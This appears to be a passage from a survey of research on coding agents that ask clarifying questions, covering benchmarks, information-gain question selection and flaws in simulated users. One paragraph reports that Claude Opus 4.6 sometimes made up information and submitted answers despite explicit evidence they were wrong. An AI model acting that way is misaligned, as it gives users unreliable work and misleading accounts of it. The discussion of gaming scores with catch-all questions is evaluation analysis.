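ClarifyGPT decides once, before the user has seen any code, whether to ask. In larger tasks, an agent may not notice a gap in the request until it has started working. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask for help. Half of its 300 tasks are changes to real codebases, and half are database questions that the agent must answer by writing an SQL query. People inserted 1,131 gaps into the tasks, of which 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" but isn't told how short a quick stop is.

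The agent can call a tool named ask_human at any time. The tool uses a language model to compare the agent's question with a stored list of gaps. If the question targets one of those gaps, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Each question can fill only one gap.

The benchmark's rules exclude gaps that a programmer could fill by convention, such as the usual number of retries. The builders also checked that models solved a task at most 5% of the time without the tool, and that at least one model did well when given all the answers. A lucky guess, which would pass in problem 42, is therefore very unlikely to pass here.

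To check that the gaps become apparent only during the work, the builders gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without access to the databases. It asked questions about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access. A test based only on the wording of the request would presumably also miss most of them.

In the first results, from April 2026, pass@3 scores were much lower when agents had to ask questions. Each model had three attempts per task.

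| Model | Database, all information given | Database, agent must ask | Codebase, all information given | Codebase, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, but each task had about four gaps, so it could rarely have succeeded. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions, but only 36% of them were relevant. On Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined score for finding gaps and asking relevant questions, Claude scored 57.5%, Gemini 44.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex 22.3%.

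Claude did not always ask a question when it noticed a problem. In 8 of 20 failed database runs where it had pursued the wrong goal or made up information, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it had the ask_human tool.

Some of the agents' failure to ask questions came from their instructions rather than from an inability to see gaps. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools. OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, solved 7% under its default settings. With a custom question tool and an instruction that it must ask or fail the task, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar changes raised the share solved by Anthropic's Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better to a ban on inferring answers from the codebase.

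Newer models have since closed much of the gap. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.67%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33%. Not all of the rise comes from better models, since Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% in the paper to 38.33% on the leaderboard. But the leaders score twice that, and because a task is almost impossible to pass without all the missing information, they must be finding everything that is missing in most of the tasks they solve. However, pass@3 doesn't measure how many irrelevant questions they ask.

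## Choosing the questions and the number of rounds

An agent that finds gaps in a request has to choose which ones to ask about, because most users won't answer more than a few questions. A question is worth asking only if different answers would lead to different programs and the user is able to answer it. For example, someone who wants the average of a list may have no opinion on what the function should return for an empty list.

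### Measuring how much an answer would settle

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, estimate how much a question would help before anyone answers it. They use expected information gain, a quantity that statisticians use to choose experiments. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If N programs are still possible and equally likely, the entropy is log2 N. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

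EIG(q) = H(before) − Σ p(a) × H(after answer a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p(a) is the probability of answer a. If all remaining programs are equally likely and each implies exactly one answer, the formula reduces to

EIG(q) = −Σ p(a) × log2 p(a),

and p(a) is simply the share of programs that imply answer a.

Suppose the request is again to sort a list, and the agent has written eight programs. Four sort in ascending order and four in descending order. In each group of four, two keep duplicates and two remove them. One of the eight raises an error if the list is empty.

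| Question | How the answers divide the eight programs | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Which programming language? | 8 | 0 bits |
| Should an empty list raise an error? | 7 and 1 | 0.54 bits |
| Ascending or descending? | 4 and 4 | 1 bit |
| What should the function return for [3, 1, 2, 2]? | 2, 2, 2 and 2 | 2 bits |

The question about empty lists would probably rule out only one of the eight programs. A question with two possible answers gains the most information when it splits the programs evenly, and one with n possible answers can gain up to log2 n bits. An agent could therefore gain the most by showing the user all eight programs and asking which is right, but then the user would have to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a penalty for the effort of answering from the gain. In their experiments the penalty is the same for every question, so it never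 changes which one the agent chooses. They treat "I don't know" replies as random noise and leave them out of the model.

The agent can't list every possible program, so it works from a sample. It writes several programs and several candidate questions, works out how each program would answer each question, and asks the question with the highest estimated gain. It then adds the user's answer to the request and starts again.

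Kobalczyk and colleagues treat the programs as equally likely because the user may want one that the model rates as improbable. They tested this choice on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions with animals, and scored how highly the model ranked the right animal at the end, from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 6.2 with equal weights, 4.1 when it weighted animals by its own probabilities, and 4.9 when it asked whatever question it judged best. The calculation made less difference for GPT-4o-mini, a better model, which scored 6.8 with equal weights and 6.6 when it wrote five questions and picked one by its own judgment.

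An agent that gives ascending and descending order equal weight will ask many users about something they consider obvious. Equal weights also can't correct a biased sample. If seven of the eight programs sort in ascending order, the estimated information gain from asking about direction is 0.54 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. If all eight do, the estimated gain is zero, so this method, like ClarifyGPT, misses an assumption that all the programs share.

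For code, Kobalczyk and colleagues used tests as questions. In a yes/no question, the agent gives an input and an output and asks whether the output is correct for that input. In an open question, the agent gives only the input, and the user supplies the output. The agent discards any program that contradicts an answer. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 47 difficult problems from APPS, a collection that includes programming-contest tasks. Each figure is the share of newly sampled programs that passed the hidden tests. "Selected" means that the agent chose the question with the highest expected gain from five candidates.

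| Questions answered | Yes/no | Yes/no, selected | Open | Open, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 35.9% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 53.9% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 67.7% | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 85.7% |
| 4 | 62.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Two selected open questions improved results more than four unselected ones. The first selected question added 32 points, the second added 15, and the last two together added about 4. On easier HumanEval problems, selection mainly saved time. After two open questions, the result was 83.9% with selection and 78.8% without it, but after four the difference was 0.3 points.

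These gains don't all come from clarification. Kobalczyk and colleagues did not remove any information from the problems, and they point out that a worked example can help a model with a task that was clear but hard. Discarding programs that fail a test also removes those with ordinary bugs. The answers were always right because they came from running the correct solution. The agent asked a fixed number of questions because the method has no rule for when to stop.

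Researchers still use the idea for other kinds of request. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, selects clarifying questions for general queries by how much a simulated answer narrows the range of likely responses.

### Asking the user to approve a test

An earlier system, TiCoder, developed mainly at Microsoft Research, used tests as questions for users. It first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which left a user study for future work. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues carried out a user study in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024).

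In one example from the TiCoder paper, a user requests a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder has a model write a set of programs and a set of tests, and runs every program on every test. It might then ask the user whether "aa_bb_cc" should return true. The user may not have noticed that the request left this open. If the user wants exactly two sequences and says no, TiCoder drops the programs that return true for that string. After one or more such questions, TiCoder returns the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the tests the user approved, which can later be used to check changes to the code.

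TiCoder chooses the test with the highest score

s = min(P, F) / max(P, F),

where P is the number of programs that pass the test and F the number that fail it. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if all programs agree, so it ranks yes/no questions in the same order as expected information gain, as long as no program crashes.

The score goes wrong when programs crash, because it leaves those programs out. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a function that computes the proportion of zeros in a list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed a test with an empty list, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The score was 8/11, or 0.73, the highest of any test. But the proportion is undefined for an empty list, so the simulated user replied "undefined" and TiCoder could not drop any programs. The 61 crashes were a fairly good sign that the user would have no answer.

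In the user study, 15 programmers each did three small tasks from MBPP. In each task they had to find the correct program among five, the other four of which had bugs. For one task they saw all five programs at once. For another they first judged whether two proposed tests were right, and for the remaining task they first filled in the outputs of two tests. In these last two tasks, TiCoder then removed the programs that contradicted the programmers' answers.

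| Measure | No questions | Judge a proposed output | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

Participants who judged tests were significantly more accurate than those who got no questions. The improvement for those who supplied outputs was not significant, and the differences in time were not significant either. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the load that participants reported.

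In theory, supplying an output gives the agent more information than approving one. In experiments by Fakhoury and colleagues, supplying outputs always worked better with a simulated user who never errs, but real people made more mistakes that way. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 for the list [1, 2, 4, 6] correctly accepted it, but half of the participants who had to write the answer themselves wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder removes every correct program. Showing an answer is also risky, because the people who wrote 3 might have approved it if it had been proposed.

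The study's design favoured TiCoder in some ways. Fakhoury and colleagues picked tests that would each catch one or two of the buggy programs, so every question was useful. The participants also worked from a written task description, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. The study therefore shows that tests help people recognise correct code, but it provides less evidence about whether tests help people decide what they want.

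In simulation, one yes/no question from TiCoder raised GPT-4's pass@1 on MBPP from 67.1% to 81.6%, and five raised it to 83.7%. Putting all the benchmark's tests for a problem into the prompt gave 80.9%, so one well-chosen question helped about as much as a set of tests written in advance. TiCoder only selects among the 100 programs that the model has already written, and at least one of those was correct for 87.4% of the problems, so a sixth question could have added little. The abstract reports an average improvement of about 46 points over all models after five questions with outputs, but the average in the paper's results table is 33.5.

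### A benchmark with one to three deleted facts

Tests suit functions with simple inputs, but many gaps are easier to ask about in words. *ClarifyCodeBench*, published in July 2026, measures how well models find such questions themselves. Two doctoral students took problems from LiveCodeBench and deleted facts from them, without adding or rewriting anything. For each deleted fact, they stored a key question and its answer. Of the 419 underspecified tasks, 199 lack one fact, 169 lack two and 51 lack three. That makes 690 key questions, or about 1.65 per task.

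In one task, "the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each step, the model must ask exactly one question or return code, for at most six rounds. GPT-4o compares the question three times with stored questions that students wrote, and takes the majority verdict. If the question matches, the model receives the stored answer. Otherwise it is told that the point is not ambiguous. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed closely with those of human reviewers, but a sensible question that the students had not thought of still counts as a miss. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) replaces the model judge with two reference programs per task that behave differently, so that running code shows whether a method reached the open decision, but it covers far fewer tasks.

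The benchmark introduces two measures. The turn-discounted key question rate, or TKQR, gives more credit for key questions that come early:

TKQR = [Σ h_i / log2(i + 1), for i = 1 to n] / [Σ 1 / log2(i + 1), for i = 1 to min(n, K)].

Here n is the number of questions the model asked and K is the number of key questions. The value h_i is 1 if question i matches a key question not yet asked, and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the best score possible with n questions.

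Suppose a task has two key questions, and only the second question the model asks matches one of them. The numerator is 1/log2 3, or 0.63. The denominator is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so TKQR is about 0.39.

Optimal round adherence, or ORA, measures whether the model asked about the right number of questions:

ORA = exp(−(n − T)² / (2σ²)), with T = K + 1 and σ ≈ 0.425 × T.

It equals 1 when n = T and 0.5 when n is off by half of T. The extra 1 in T stands for the final step, in which the model writes code. But n counts only the steps in which the model asks a question, so the formula, taken literally, sets the target one question too high.

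The table applies both formulas to a task with two key questions.

| What the model asks before writing code | TKQR | ORA |
|---|---|---|
| One key question | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| A miss, then a key question | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Both key questions | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Both key questions, then a miss | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three misses | 0 | 1.00 |

A model that asks one key question and guesses the other fact gets a perfect TKQR, because the denominator is smaller when the model asks fewer questions. If it then asks a second question that misses, its score drops to 0.61, so a model can score higher on TKQR by stopping after a hit. ORA depends only on the number of questions, so three useless ones score 1. The only row with two perfect scores includes an unnecessary question. A count of the key questions found, alongside the number asked, would be easier to interpret than either measure.

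### Few questions, and few of them the right ones

The first results are for models from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | ORA | Pass@1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1% |
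| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions when it needed about 1.65. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out a long chain of thought before it replies, made it ask slightly fewer questions and left its TKQR unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than there were gaps, and most of them did not address any gap. GPT-5 asked fairly few questions but had the best pass rate, so a model that codes well can evidently make up for some missing facts by guessing.

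When a task lacked one fact, the most successful model, DeepSeek-V3.2, found it 30% of the time. When a task lacked two, no model found both more than 8% of the time, and when it lacked three, almost no model ever found them all. *ClarifyCodeBench* describes this as a sharp decline in ability, though it is roughly what one would expect if each of several missing facts were as hard to find as a single one. Gemini, the model that found both facts 8% of the time, found single missing facts 27% of the time, and 0.27 × 0.27 is about 7%.

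The models asked about some kinds of gaps far more often than others. Three of them always asked about missing numerical precision, such as the number of decimal places, although the benchmark probably has only a few such cases. No model asked about more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break ties. A model can routinely check for missing precision in any task, but it has to think through the algorithm to notice that two items might tie. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that agents working on existing codebases cover the overall intent better than details such as code structure.

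### Newer models and a stricter filter

*CONTRA* provides results on the same 419 tasks for newer models, with at most five questions per task and low reasoning effort. It also tests a method that combines ideas from ClarifyGPT and expected information gain:

1. The model writes candidate questions over several passes, each with two plausible answers.
2. It discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. In the latter case it must cite the text that gives the answer.
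3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven inputs. The question survives if, on some input, at least two programs in each group agree among themselves and the two groups disagree.
4. It asks one surviving question, reads the answer, and then either picks another or stops.

Under the majority rule in step 3, a bug in one program no longer triggers a question, as it can in ClarifyGPT. The method also partly solves the problem of shared guesses, although an agent still can't ask about a possibility that its model doesn't generate. Even if all of a model's programs for problem 42 add 1, CONTRA would have the model write three programs that add 2, provided it had generated the question.

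In the table below, recall is the share of key questions that the agent asked. For precision, questions about the 80 complete tasks again count as misses.

| Model | Recall, alone | Precision, alone | TKQR, alone | Recall, CONTRA | Precision, CONTRA | TKQR, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.1% | 59.3% | 0.16 | 36.7% | 50.2% | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0% | 41.8% | 0.17 | 36.5% | 36.6% | 0.36 |
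| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.8% | 44.7% | 0.34 | 44.3% | 58.7% | 0.45 |

Without help, these models did little better than those of 2025. GPT-5.5's questions were mostly good, but it asked only about one for every three tasks. It found 15.1% of the 690 key questions with a precision of 59.3%, which implies about 176 questions over 499 tasks. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code found 6% of the key questions and OpenHands, an open-source agent, found 8%, compared with 21% for CONTRA.

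These figures may be low partly because the benchmark's prompt lets a model write code without asking whenever it judges the request clear. *SWE-Clar* instructs agents to clarify critical details and lets them decide when to stop. There, the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions that tested its understanding of the client's requirements. That score counts what the agent learned from files or inferred correctly, as well as what it learned by asking.

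Asking more of the key questions improved the code only slightly. GPT-5.5's recall more than doubled with CONTRA, but its pass@1 on the underspecified tasks rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Gemini's rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Most likely, the models already guessed many of the deleted facts correctly or had memorized the published problems. Expected information gain and CONTRA's filter both favor questions whose answers would change the program. Neither accounts for how often the model's default guess would have been right, which determines how much a question improves the code.

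### One question at a time or several at once

ClarifyCodeBench allows one question per message, while an agent in ClarEval can ask several. Li and colleagues measure coverage as the share of missing goals and conditions that the agent's questions bring up. They also report the average turn at which an agent clarifies a condition, but this average excludes conditions the agent never clarified. Aider with GPT-5 therefore looks quick, tying for second place with an average of 1.58 turns, although it recovered only 40% of the missing conditions. Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93% and averaged 1.90 turns.

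To correct for this, Li and colleagues combine the two into efficiency-adjusted recall:

EAR = (1 / number of missing conditions) × Σ 1 / log2(turn + 1),

where the sum covers the conditions that the agent clarified. A condition counts fully if the agent clarifies it in turn 1, 0.63 in turn 2 and 0.5 in turn 3. GPT5-Coder leads with 0.72, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.61, and Aider drops to 0.29. Unlike TKQR, the formula divides by all the missing conditions, so an agent gains nothing by stopping early.

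GPT5-Coder scored well on EAR because it tended to put all its questions into one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the data type in one turn and the sort order two turns later. EAR counts turns rather than questions, so the communicator in Wu's Fibonacci example, which sent more than twenty questions at once, would get a perfect score if those questions happened to cover every gap.

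ClarEval's coverage figures are much higher than ClarifyCodeBench's. All eleven agents covered at least 77% of the missing key intents in their first reply. They could ask several questions at once, the prompt told them not to guess, and some of the gaps were obvious, as in a request to "process" a list of integers. However, every agent covered a smaller share of the key intents over a whole dialogue than in a single reply, and GPT5-Coder's coverage fell from 87% to 53%. More turns should not reduce coverage, so the two settings probably differ in more than length.

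An agent that sends all its questions together saves the user from waiting between messages, but it can't use one answer to decide whether the next question is still necessary. CONTRA's experiments with GPT-5-mini suggest that using answers this way avoids many unnecessary questions. Adding step 4, in which the agent reads each answer before it picks another question or stops, raised precision from 21.0% to 36.2% and lowered recall from 36.7% to 34.6%. The agent asked about 660 questions instead of 1,210 and missed only about 15 more of the 690 key questions.

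## Who answers: simulated users and how they distort results

In nearly all experiments on clarifying questions, a language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. If this simulated user reveals something the agent didn't ask about, or gives a wrong answer, the agent's score changes even though its questions are no better or worse.

Studies differ in what they let the simulated user see and say. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, then let coding agents question a second GPT-4o that had the full text. The table compares this design with four others.

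| Study | What the answering model sees | What it may reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Fard | Original problem, altered problem, agent's response | Answers that restore the altered requirements |
| Mu and colleagues | The request and the correct tests | Answers in its own words |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Full issue, and the files that need changing | Only what this material contains, otherwise "I don't have that information" |
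| *ClarifyCodeBench* | Stored key questions and answers | The stored answer if a question matches, otherwise that the point is not ambiguous |
| *SWE-Clar* | Complete requirements and the conversation so far | Answers within the scope of the question, after a second model approves them |

### How leaks and wrong answers add up

Suppose a program will fail unless the agent learns one missing fact. Let q be the probability that the agent asks about it, a the probability that the simulated user then answers correctly, and l the probability that it gives the fact away unasked. The agent learns the fact with probability

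q × a + (1 − q) × l.

The table applies this to two imaginary agents, one that asks the right question half the time (q = 0.5) and one that never asks (q = 0).

| Simulated user | Agent that asks half the time | Agent that never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, never leaks | 50% | 0% |
| Right 60% of the time, never leaks | 30% | 0% |
| Always right, leaks 40% of the time | 70% | 40% |
| Right 60% of the time, leaks 40% of the time | 50% | 40% |

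Wrong answers make asking look less useful than it is. Leaks inflate both agents' scores, especially the score of the agent that never asks. In the last row, the two faults cancel out for the agent that asks, which learns the fact as often as it would from a perfect user, but its lead over the other agent shrinks from 50 points to 10. A simulated user can therefore be faulty even when the total score is believable.

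A wrong answer can be worse than none, because the model may drop a correct guess, and the formula does not account for this.

### Facts that nobody asked for

In HumanEvalComm, GPT-3.5 grades and answers the agent's questions in a single call, and it can see the original problem. It is prompted to give answers that "recover the modified requirements", which encourages it to reveal the missing fact whatever the agent asked. It is also told to return an empty answer if the agent asks no questions, but it often failed to do so.

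Wu and Fard had six graduate students check 60 responses per model, with two students judging each response. A good answer restores the missing information.

| Model | Good answers, when the model asked | Missing fact revealed, when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 50.0% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 32.5% |
| CodeQwen1.5 Chat | 100% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 41.9% | 34.8% |
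| Okanagan | 31.5% | 0% |

The two perfect scores are weak evidence because CodeLlama and CodeQwen rarely asked anything, so their samples can have contained only a few questions. Okanagan asked far more often, so its 31.5% is better supported. Some of the shortfall comes from Okanagan's questions, since even a correct answer to an irrelevant question restores no missing information. But the students found only 53.3% of the answers acceptable, so Okanagan's gain of 8 points in pass@1 may understate the gain its questions could have produced with a competent user.

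The leaks probably began with a formatting problem. The open models often ignored the instruction to return only code and added an explanation. The evaluator sometimes mistook this text for questions, graded it as good and supplied answers. The effect appears in the published scores, where CodeQwen asked questions in 4.82% of its responses by the benchmark's own count, but the evaluator found good questions in 41.68%.

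DeepSeek Coder did worse in Okanagan's loop than on its own, but leaks from the evaluator may explain the whole difference. About 69% of the plain model's responses contained no questions. If the evaluator leaked the missing fact in 38% of those cases, the plain model got help it hadn't asked for on roughly 200 of the 762 problems. It solved only 58 more problems than the loop did, so its lead would disappear if it solved three in ten of those 200 only because of the leaks.

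Wu and Fard give the evaluator's leaks as one reason some plain models beat Okanagan. Its leak rate ranged from 0% to 41% across models, so it could affect the ranking, although they argue elsewhere that it can't because every model had the same evaluator.

The same problem may affect the reworded prompt that lifted ChatGPT 3.5 slightly above Okanagan. With that prompt, ChatGPT asked questions in 27.24% of its responses, but the evaluator graded 36.19% as good, so at least 8.95% of the responses earned a good grade without asking a question. With another version of the prompt, which included a worked example, the difference between the two rates was 18 points. ChatGPT's low leak rate in the audit presumably applies only to the original prompt, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better questions.

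A vague question can also draw out a fact the agent never identified. In one problem, the function must count how often a substring occurs in a string, and the altered version omits the instruction to count overlapping cases. DeepSeek Coder asked about missing and empty substrings, and asked whether there were "any specific constraints or requirements". The evaluator answered the last question by saying there were none except to count overlapping cases, and graded the questions as good. An agent could get credit this way by ending every message with the same catch-all question.

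Wu and Fard report that the final program in this example passed every test, but the code they print resumes searching after the end of each match, so it misses overlapping matches.

### Answers taken from the tests

To test ClarifyGPT, Mu and colleagues gave the simulated user the same tests they used to check the program. They hadn't removed anything from the problems, so the simulated user had no fuller request to consult, but the tests' inputs and expected outputs show what the user wants. When ClarifyGPT asks whether to sort a list in ascending or descending order, for example, the simulated user can find the answer in a test.

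Seeing the tests can raise a model's score substantially, even without clarifying questions. When Fakhoury and colleagues put the tests in the prompt, GPT-4's pass@1 on MBPP rose by about 14 points. With human answers, ClarifyGPT gained about 10 points on a checked subset of MBPP. A useful control would have been to give GPT-4 the tests directly.

But the simulated user's access to the tests isn't enough to produce a large gain. GPT-Engineer got its answers under the same conditions, and its questions improved the results far less than ClarifyGPT's did. The agent still had to ask questions to which the tests were relevant.

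The human study has the same weakness as the simulation because the ten participants also saw the tests and were told to answer from the information in the questionnaire. The table shows GPT-4's pass@1 with each source of answers.

| Source of answers | Original tests | About 100 tests per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 70.96% | 51.52% |
| Simulated user | 78.69% | 58.47% |
| Human participants | 80.80% | 60.19% |

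The simulated user achieved about 80% of the human gain on both sets of tests. Mu and colleagues conclude that it is a good stand-in for people. But they compared a model reading tests with people reading tests, and none of the participants had to work out what they themselves wanted from the program.

The right-hand column does count in favour of the study. The questionnaires were for the original benchmark, which has about three tests per problem, yet the human answers also raised the score on the larger set by nearly 9 points. The answers must therefore have conveyed something more general than the expected outputs of three cases.

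### Limiting what the simulated user knows

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried to limit the simulated user to what the person who reported the issue would know. It answers only from the material it has and otherwise says it doesn't have the information. An agent that asks about implementation details may therefore waste a turn, as DeepSeek-V2 often did.

They made one exception by telling the simulated user which files needed changing. People who report bugs often don't know this, and an agent can find it by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of the issues for which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. DeepSeek-V2 resolved 13.2% and 4.6%, respectively.

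The effect on overall scores was limited because the agents didn't often ask. Claude obtained locations for 9% of issues and DeepSeek for 31%. If the locations caused the whole difference, they added about 2 points to Claude's resolve rate and 2.6 to DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek resolved only about 7% of issues, so 2.6 points would be more than a third of its successes. The true effect could be smaller, because the agents chose when to ask and the issues may have differed in other ways.

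*ClarifyCodeBench* uses the strictest design. Each stored answer comes directly from the text annotators deleted, so a correct match can't produce an invented answer or reveal a second gap. The remaining risk is that GPT-4o misjudges whether a question matches, but its judgments agree closely with those of human reviewers.

But when GPT-4o misses a match, or the agent finds a real gap that the annotators overlooked, the standard reply is false and gives the agent a reason to guess. "I don't have that information" would at least show that the information is missing. The strict design prevents most leaks, but it can make a good agent look worse.

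Even correct answers don't fully replace a complete request. In a preliminary experiment for *ClarifyCodeBench*, models that received all the stored questions and answers scored slightly lower than models that got the complete request from the start.

### Checking each reply before the agent sees it

The simulated client in SWE-Clar has a harder job because it must explain whole software projects, and fixed answers would not cover everything an agent might reasonably ask. The prompts in *SWE-Clar* require the client to answer a focused question fully, including any conditions that apply, and to correct false assumptions. If the agent asks for all the requirements at once, the client must ask which part of the project the agent wants to discuss, and may not choose a part itself and start explaining the rules. A catch-all question like DeepSeek Coder's would get little information from this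 client.

A second model, the supervisor, has the same information as the client and reads each draft reply. It sends back any draft that contradicts the requirements, invents rules, leaves out something the question called for, or reveals tests or unrelated requirements. The agent sees only the approved reply.

The supervisor sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, or 12.7%. The researchers then compared the first drafts with the final replies:

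| First draft | Final reply | Share of the 561 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 46.0% |
| Right | Right | 43.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 2.9% |

The review therefore corrected about 258 replies and spoiled about 16. Nearly half of the rejected drafts were already correct. Some of these may have revealed too much, which a correctness check doesn't detect, and others may have needed no revision.

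About 300 first drafts (6.8% of all replies) were wrong. At that rate, if errors were independent, an agent that asked five questions would have a 30% chance of receiving at least one wrong answer. This matters in SWE-Clar because a single failed test fails the whole project. After review, 58 of the revised replies (1.3% of the total) were still wrong, which lowers the chance over five questions to about 6%.

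Both rates are minimums because *SWE-Clar* gives no error rate for the 3,857 replies that the supervisor approved immediately. The client and the supervisor also run on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so if one misreads a requirement, the other may well make the same mistake. A supervisor built on a different model, or a human check of a random sample of approved replies, would better show how many errors get through.

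### Simulated novices and experts

A simulated user who knows the requirements perfectly may answer accurately but still be unlike a real person. Yang, Xie and colleagues tried to represent users with different levels of programming skill in their benchmark *Talk2Code* (AAAI 2026) by defining six characters: two novices (a student from another field and a product manager), two intermediate users (a hobbyist and a computer science student), and two experts (a software engineer and a senior developer).

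One example is a program that converts symbols for musical notes into numbers of beats. The novice asks how a Python dictionary works and gets a discussion of error handling. The intermediate user has to keep answering questions about invalid symbols after showing that they understand the task. The expert specifies a list of integers, and the model ignores this requirement.

The benchmark contains 2,664 dialogues, written partly by volunteers and partly with GPT-4o. In one task, a model reads a finished dialogue with the final code removed and writes the program. In the other, it talks for up to ten turns with Llama 3.3 70B, which plays one of the six characters, before writing the program. The table shows the share of programs that passed all tests.

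| Model | Novice, finished dialogue | Novice, own dialogue | Intermediate, finished | Intermediate, own | Expert, finished | Expert, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 33% | 50% | 37% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 30% | 48% | 33% | 45% | 36% |
| o1-mini | 47% | 27% | 51% | 31% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 29% | 50% | 33% | 43% | 35% |
| GLM-4-9B | 31% | 9% | 38% | 10% | 33% | 14% |

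All five models did worse when they had to obtain the information themselves. For every model in the table, the drop was at least as large with intermediate users as with novices, although Yang and colleagues emphasise the decline with novices. The drop was smallest with experts. GPT-4o, for example, lost 13 points with novices, 15 with intermediate users and 9 with experts.

These differences are weak evidence about real novices, because Llama could see the problem description and the reference answer in every role and had to pretend not to understand them. A real product manager may have no idea yet what the program should do with invalid symbols, in which case even careful questioning won't elicit an answer.

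Talk2Code also has GPT-4o rate the dialogues for qualities such as clarity and mental effort. In the main results, GPT-4o gave its own dialogues the highest average rating of any model at all three skill levels. Its ratings agreed well with those of three human experts on 200 dialogues, so the result may be fair, but using a different judge would rule out the possibility that GPT-4o favored its own dialogues.

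### What real users do differently

Real users lose patience with repeated questions, but a simulated user answers the twentieth as carefully as the first and never quits. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a person. Experiments with simulated users are therefore likely to overstate the benefit of later rounds, which many people would never reach.

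Real users also make mistakes about what they want, as some participants in the TiCoder study did when they had to supply a test's output. An agent that treats every answer as certain will do better with a simulated user than with users who make such mistakes.

SWE-Clar draws on real conversations between clients and freelancers on Upwork, where clients sometimes changed their requirements. The benchmark keeps only the final requirements, so its simulated client answers according to them from the first message. This favours agents that ask everything at the start, because the answers never go out of date.

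Even the artificially incomplete requests differ from real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had marked as underspecified. The real ones contained more code snippets, error messages, links and instructions for reproducing the problem, along with unfinished sentences and thinking aloud. An agent can often use an error message to find the fault without asking, so tests with artificial requests may overstate how much it needs to ask.

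Researchers can use recorded conversations to check a simulated user against a real one. According to *SWE-Clar*, the SWE-Together benchmark builds its tasks from real coding sessions and measures how faithfully its simulated user reproduces the original requests. This comparison can show whether the simulated user's goals match the real user's, but not how the real user would have answered a question that nobody asked in the original session.

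## Agents that read the repository before they ask

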